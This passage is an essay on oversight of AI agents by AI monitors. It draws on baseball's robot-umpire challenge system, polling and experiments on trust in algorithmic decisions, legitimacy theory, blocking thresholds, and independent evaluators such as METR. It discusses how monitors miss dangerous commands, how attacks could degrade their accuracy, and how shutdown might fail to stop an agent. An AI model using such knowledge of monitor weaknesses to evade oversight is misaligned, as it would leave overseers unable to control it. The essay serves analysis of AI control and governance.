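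MLB fans became less enthusiastic about automated calls as the change approached. Seton Hall Sports Poll (2025) found that their support was 52% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 47% in March 2025. Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* (2026) reports that it fell to 45% that October and 42% in March 2026. Among all US adults, support dropped from 34% to 22% in the last of those years. The pollsters changed the question from whether people would like to see the system to whether they looked forward to it, which may explain some of the fall. In the 2026 poll, 73% of fans accepted human error as part of umpiring, and fans opposed reviewing every pitch by 45% to 31%.

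The first season went smoothly. Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 per game, of which 5,686 succeeded. Catchers succeeded on 59% of their challenges, batters on 49% and pitchers on 40%. After three weeks, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* described the system as routine.

Some players changed their minds. The pitcher Tayler Saucedo wrote in 2025 that he had always opposed the technology until he experienced it. Bleacher Report's *MLB Pitcher Says Potential ABS Robot-Umpire Rule Change Would 'Ruin Baseball'* reports that 63.4% of 134 major-league players polled that year opposed robot umpires. KTOP-AM's *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy* (2026) reports that most of the players at the July 2026 All-Star Game were positive about challenges. The All-Star players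 were answering reporters' questions about a milder system than the one in the poll, so the two results don't measure a change of opinion. Seton Hall's last poll came before opening day, so it can't show how a season of use affected fans' views.

The compromise leaves most wrong calls uncorrected. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so the 54% overstates how often umpires are wrong overall. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* estimates from an earlier trial that players challenged 2–3% of calls and won about half of them, while another 5.5% of calls were wrong and stood. Umpires were therefore right about 93% of the time, and challenges corrected only about a fifth of their errors. At that rate, a typical game in 2026 would have had 11 or 12 wrong calls, of which challenges corrected two or three. Players try to save their challenges for important pitches, so challenges probably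 prevent a larger share of the harm.

Most players and fans did not want full automation, even though it would correct nearly all of these errors. The league may not have rejected it permanently. At midseason, Manfred said the league was "letting the dust settle on the challenge system" for now (Newsday, 2026).

Challenges like those in baseball could reduce an AI monitor's false alarms but would do little about its misses. In baseball, every wrong call hurts one of two teams, and both are watching. A user whose harmless command is wrongly blocked notices and can object, but when a monitor wrongly allows a dangerous command, often nobody notices until the damage is done.

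### Trust that follows performance

Most of these remedies would work just as well for a bad system. In the University of Exeter's announcement, Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI may stress human shortcomings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. Dietvorst's participants wanted the right to make adjustments even when these barely affected the result, so a company could gain users' acceptance by giving them an override that does almost nothing.

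Trust does harm when the system is untrustworthy. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI that favoured some racial groups. The participants' choices mirrored its bias, according to the University of Washington (2025). A campaign that made these people trust the AI more would have made their hiring less fair.

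Making people trust a machine more is different from making their trust match its performance. The table shows how often a hypothetical reviewer would reach the right final decision after seeing a monitor's yes-or-no verdict and choosing whether to follow it.

| Reviewer | Monitor right 90% of the time | Monitor right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wary: follows 80% of correct verdicts and 40% of wrong ones | 78% | 72% |
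| Trusting: follows 95% of correct verdicts and 90% of wrong ones | 86.5% | 61% |
| Discerning: follows 95% of correct verdicts and 40% of wrong ones | 91.5% | 81% |

Persuading the wary reviewer to become a trusting one improves decisions if the monitor is right more than about 77% of the time and makes them worse otherwise. Anyone who does this therefore needs to know how accurate the monitor is and to keep checking, because an attack or a change in the agent's work could push its accuracy below that level. Helping the reviewer become discerning improves decisions with either monitor.

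People who know a subject can be fairly good at telling when an AI is right. In Yi and colleagues' study of ear images, when the AI contradicted clinicians' first diagnoses, they adopted about 85% of its correct answers and between a quarter and a third of its wrong ones. Users of a coding agent could develop some of the same skill by practicing on planted commands, if they were told afterwards which of the monitor's verdicts were wrong.

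Baseball fans get no such feedback about the machine. The scoreboard shows them the umpire's mistakes in almost every game, but those mistakes are judged by the cameras' measurement, which is assumed to be correct. The league puts the system's margin of error at about a sixth of an inch. ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) points out that some calls were overturned by less than that, so the umpires may have been right on some of them. A company would mislead its users in the same way if it showed them every dangerous command they had approved and none that its monitor had allowed.

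## Can oversight that works still lack legitimacy?

A company could publish every mistake its AI monitor and its human reviewers make, and convince everyone that the monitor is better. Some people would still object that nobody gave the company the right to let a machine decide. Their objection concerns legitimacy, which has two senses. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people accept an authority's right to decide. An authority has normative legitimacy if its right to decide is justified, whatever people think.

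Public acceptance and justification can exist without each other. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes research in China in which people considered policies, even online censorship, more legitimate when the government acted through law, despite the lack of guaranteed rights or independent courts. Acting through law does not justify censorship, so the policy gained acceptance without gaining much justification. The reverse happens when the losers of a fair election refuse to accept the result.

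Abiri uses "legitimacy" only in the first sense, to mean that the people subject to a power widely believe it is exercised rightfully. Researchers can measure that belief, and governments depend on it for cooperation. But by this definition, sham oversight would be legitimate if nobody recognized it as a sham, so we need another standard to decide whether oversight deserves acceptance.

### Results, procedure and authorisation

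An authority can claim a right to decide because it gets good results, because it follows fair procedures, or because the people it governs authorised it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly distinguishes outcome, procedure and structure, where structure means who sets a system's objectives and who has a voice in its development. In its example, an AI that evaluates job applicants might recommend every group at the same rate, yet applicants might have no way to correct its mistakes, and its developers might have excluded disabled people from its development.

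The same questions apply to an AI that decides what another AI may do. Suppose a city benefits office uses an AI agent to update claimants' records and start or stop payments. A second AI monitors the agent and blocks actions it judges dangerous.

| Ground for the right to decide | What it requires of the monitor | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | It stops more harmful actions than staff would, with few false alarms. | A claimant may have no way to challenge a wrong block. |
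| Fair procedure | It applies published rules consistently, gives reasons and allows appeals. | The software vendor may have written the rules. |
| Popular authorisation | The elected council, or a body answerable to it, adopted the rules and can change them. | The monitor may work badly. |

A monitor that developers use on their own projects raises few of these questions, because they chose it, can switch it off and bear most of the losses. Benefit claimants chose neither the agent nor the monitor, and they can't take their claim to another office. They may not know that the monitor exists. If it wrongly blocks a payment, they see only that the money has not arrived.

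Abiri argues that good performance does not amount to authorisation, and offers social media as proof. The platforms let far more people publish, but the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech. This proof is weaker than it seems, because people also disagreed about whether the platforms' effects were good. A monitor that everyone agreed was effective would be a better test, but no such case exists yet.

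### How people react to machines that decide for them

Researchers have studied perceived legitimacy mostly where AI replaces officials, so their results apply to AI-based oversight only by analogy. Naomi Aoki (2021) found in an online experiment that people initially trusted the AI more when they were told that humans were still in the decision loop. They were responding to a statement, so an organisation could presumably get the same effect even if those humans couldn't change anything.

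Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed people in the UK about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. The 1,198 people in the analysis each read one scenario per area. Some scenarios described officials doing the work as they do now, some described AI doing it and emphasised the benefits, and the rest did the same but added a paragraph about one risk of using AI. After each scenario, people rated their trust in government and their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions.

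| Scenario | Sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| The same, but its decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| The same, but government comes to depend on it | 5.43 |
| The same, but its workings are opaque | 5.43 |

Scenarios describing the AI's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but people also felt less in control. When a scenario mentioned a risk, trust fell below the level recorded for officials, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

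No scenario described officials who had become more efficient, so the rise in trust may come from better service rather than from AI. The scenarios also didn't warn that officials' decisions can be opaque or hard to challenge, and a paragraph of criticism might lower trust in any institution. The loss of control in the benefits-only scenario is stronger evidence of an effect of AI, because better service alone seems unlikely to make people feel less in control.

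Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI until people notice what they have given up. Their experiment makes this plausible but can't confirm it, because they did not follow participants over time.

In another experiment, reported in *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) paired up participants, nearly all of them students, who had earned tokens worth money through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle. Participants could ask for either an uninvolved person or an algorithm to redistribute the tokens within each pair, and they then judged the result. The algorithm was based on a survey of 506 people about what would be fair.

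Participants chose the algorithm over a human decision-maker in 63% of cases. Fear of bias does not explain this preference, because the figure was 64% when the human could see which participants shared their taste in paintings and might have favoured them. But participants then rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on seven-point scales of satisfaction and fairness, even after the researchers controlled for what each person gained or lost.

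The algorithm annoyed people by handling each type of token separately. It could share out what someone had earned by effort but let the partner keep a lucky win, which no common principle of fairness supports. About 13% of its decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. Chugunova and Luhan suggest that a more consistent algorithm would probably overcome the dissatisfaction, but their results make this doubtful, because people still rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher when both were consistent. The gap is itself uncertain, because the difference in fairness ratings halved and could have been due to chance in a wider analysis that included people who had not been offered a choice.

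That wider analysis also tested authorisation on a small scale. People who could choose the type of decision-maker were no more satisfied than people who had to accept one, and they did not think the decisions were fairer. This suggests that asking people to approve a monitor in advance may not make them happier with what it does, although splitting a few euros is a poor model of political consent.

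### The case for refusing a better guardian

Clients may overrule an accountant who knows better. One could argue that a city's residents may likewise refuse an AI monitor, even if it would protect them better than their own officials. Residents may also be owed reasons, someone to hold responsible and a way to appeal, and a monitor can have a high catch rate without offering any of these.

The philosopher Seth Lazar supports the argument about reasons. As Abiri recounts, Lazar holds that people who build and deploy powerful algorithms owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the system governs them legitimately. A monitor can easily attach an explanation to every block, but the explanation is useful only if the claimant can check it against a published rule. A claimant could check "This change affects more than 50 accounts and no supervisor approved it"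 but not "high risk".

A machine is harder to hold responsible than a person because it can't resign, pay damages or face voters. But a person can be responsible for the machine without approving each of its decisions. The head of a benefits office can be responsible for choosing an AI monitor, just as she is responsible for the office's payroll software.

In the British experiment on visas and parking permits, appeals mattered more to people than the involvement of officials. An appeal can take place after the machine has acted, as long as somebody can still correct the result.

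So these arguments are strong reasons to give people authority somewhere in the system, but much weaker reasons to have a person approve every action. A city could let its AI monitor make all the routine decisions and still give residents an explanation, an official who is responsible for the decisions, and a way to appeal.

### When the refusal costs other people

When an organisation refuses a safer monitor, much of the resulting harm falls on others. Suppose a company's 100 engineers vote to keep approving commands themselves, and its 50,000 customers bear the resulting losses. The engineers can't consent on the customers' behalf. A vote by the customers would better justify the refusal, but the minority who wanted the monitor would still face the extra risk.

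*Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article, argues that policymakers must consider consumers' views about algorithms, for reasons of democratic legitimacy and practical effect, even if regulators end up overriding those views. The article also reports that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human in a range of scenarios, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their preferences. Officials who require human review in the public's name should therefore check that the public wants it.

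The argument from other people's safety depends on the monitor being safer, and nobody can yet measure the chance of a common-cause failure. The argument could also justify too much, because if saving lives were enough to create a right to rule, any sufficiently competent dictator would have that right.

How far the argument applies may depend on how much people agree about what counts as harm. Nearly everyone agrees that the benefits agent must not erase the payment records, so a monitor's high catch rate for such actions is a strong reason to use it. But people disagree about whether the office should stop payments to a claimant who misses an appointment, and a monitor that allows the agent to do this favors one side of a political dispute. Nobody can calculate a catch rate for such cases until someone has decided which actions are wrong, and that is the decision the public has the strongest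 claim to make.

### A reviewer who changes nothing

An organisation that finds real accountability too expensive may be tempted to keep a reviewer for show, since Aoki found that merely assuring people that a human is involved raises their trust. Suppose one employee has to approve 3,000 of the agent's actions in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than ten seconds for each, even without breaks. The organisation could truthfully announce that a person approves every action, and most people would wrongly assume that this person could catch mistakes.

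Johann Laux, who has written about human oversight under the EU's AI Act, warns that trust in an ineffective overseer is misplaced and may harm the people who trust it. Abiri describes a wider practice of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations display policies, training and review boards that change little. People who accept a system because of such a display have not really consented to it, just as buyers have not really consented to a contract if the seller misdescribed the goods.

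It is fair to hold a reviewer accountable for a decision only if the reviewer has the time and information to make it and the power to refuse. Without these, having a human answer for each decision does not justify keeping a reviewer who seldom catches an error.

To find out whether acceptance depends on deception, the office could publish how many planted dangerous actions the reviewer stops and how often the reviewer overrules the machine. If people still want the reviewer after reading those figures, their choice is informed, and the office can weigh it against the harm to others.

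### Moving human authority from actions to rules

People could decide which rules the monitor applies, how cautious it is, who audits it, who hears appeals and when to shut it down, instead of approving individual actions. Each of these powers addresses a different objection.

| What people control | Objection it meets | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Nobody we chose set these standards. | The monitor may misapply a rule in an unusual case. |
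| Threshold for blocking | The company decides how much risk we bear. | Nobody considers my particular case. |
| Audits | We have only the seller's word that it works. | Harm can happen before an auditor finds the fault. |
| Appeals | I can't challenge a wrong decision. | Some damage is irreversible. |
| Shutdown | We have lost control of the system. | The office may no longer be able to work without it. |

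Abiri's proposal for rules is "public constitutional AI". Anthropic already steers its models with written principles it calls a constitution. Abiri would have public institutions write and regularly revise such principles, and publish their reasons. Legislatures or agencies would do this for government systems, and regulators could supervise codes for private ones. Abiri would reserve the full process for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities, or legal and administrative decisions. The benefits office's system would qualify, but an ordinary coding agent probably would not.

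Written rules can't settle every case. A rule can forbid deleting shared files without permission and still leave unclear whether the request "clean up old branches" gives permission. Someone has to interpret the request, and under this arrangement the monitor does so first.

The threshold for blocking can separate a political judgment from a technical one. Suppose the monitor estimates the probability *s* that an action is dangerous. Allowing the action has an expected loss of *sM*, where *M* is the harm from a miss, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *s*)*A*, where *A* is the harm from a false alarm. The monitor should therefore block the action when

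*s* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If the city council decides that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should block any action with more than about a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. If the council decides that a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%. The council can choose this ratio without technical expertise. The monitor estimates *s*, the chance that an action is dangerous, which requires no authority. But this works only if the estimates are accurate. If actions that the monitor rates at 2% turn out to be dangerous 10% of the time, the council's choice will not have the effect it intended.

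### Distrust as a design principle

Auditors have to check those estimates, and they can fail too. Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect from those who review and correct it afterwards. Both may lack the necessary skill or have bad incentives. For example, an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient with a client.

Laux's remedy is "institutionalised distrust", which draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's account of democracy. Sztompka argues that democracies earn trust by preparing for the failures and abuses of people in power, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux condenses this into six principles for human oversight of AI:

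- **Justification:** organisations explain why they use a system and show that its overseers are competent.
- **Periodic mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, so that one person's bias or corruption matters less.
- **Limited powers:** overseeing bodies check one another, and none can take over the whole process.
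- **Accountability:** people can complain, appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the public can find out how human oversight works and how well it performs.

Some of these conflict. For example, rotation protects auditors' independence but removes them just as they have learned how a system works. The number of auditors also matters when they decide as a group. If three auditors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. Two such auditors would disagree in 32% of cases and need some way to break the tie.

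Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. This is a serious limitation for AI-based oversight, because people who miss dangerous commands mostly lack attention and information, not honesty. The principles would work better for auditors who run planted tests than for employees who approve commands all day. Laux also wrote mainly about public institutions, and a private company can ignore the principles unless the law requires them or its customers demand them.

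Appeals take little staff time because they involve few cases. If the benefits agent attempts a million harmless actions and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, that makes 4,000 wrong blocks. If one in 20 leads to an appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, staff will spend 100 hours on them. Spending ten seconds reading each of the million actions would take almost 2,800 hours. However, claimants can appeal only if the office tells them about the block, and an appeal can't restore records that the monitor allowed the agent to erase. The office would have to offer compensation for those losses.

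The EU's AI Act requires a stop button for high-risk systems, but the button gives little control if nobody dares to press it. In the UK experiment, dependence on AI was among the risks that most increased people's sense of lost control. The office could reduce this dependence by regularly practising a day's work without the AI. It would also have to ensure that shutting down the monitor stopped the agent. Otherwise, pressing the button would remove the only check on the agent's actions.

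### Assessors inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It also said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

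Dmytro Sizov's October 2026 report for InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, describes the terms for publishing METR's reports. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

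In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than the one Sizov describes. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

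METR disclosed all this and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment about what it means. That is a lot to ask, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts might have read it differently, and Laux's principle of collective decisions is meant for such cases.

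These terms still give METR more freedom than it had with OpenAI a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post. A company with that power can block an unfavourable report without readers ever knowing it existed. OpenAI had said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots, and that it hoped they would foster trust. An assessment does less to earn that trust if the company must approve what is published.

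Access also doesn't guarantee good tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important as well. Repeatable tests would be especially useful for evaluating AI monitors. For example, METR could plant dangerous commands and record how many a monitor stopped. Another group could then run the same test, and the public would not have to rely on either group's interpretation of confidential documents.

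Embedded assessors partly meet the objection that people have only a company's word for its safety, and the Swiss survey on trust suggests that they may also make AI-based oversight more acceptable. But assessors do not give a company public authority to set the rules. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Those examiners work for bodies created by law that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

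Abiri similarly argues that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, can make the process fairer but can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. A legislature could narrow that gap in legitimacy for AI by deciding which systems need outside assessors, who appoints them, what companies may redact and who can act on the findings. Voters could then change the arrangement. Some would still want a person to approve every action, and they could argue for that with the catch rates of human and AI oversight available to them.
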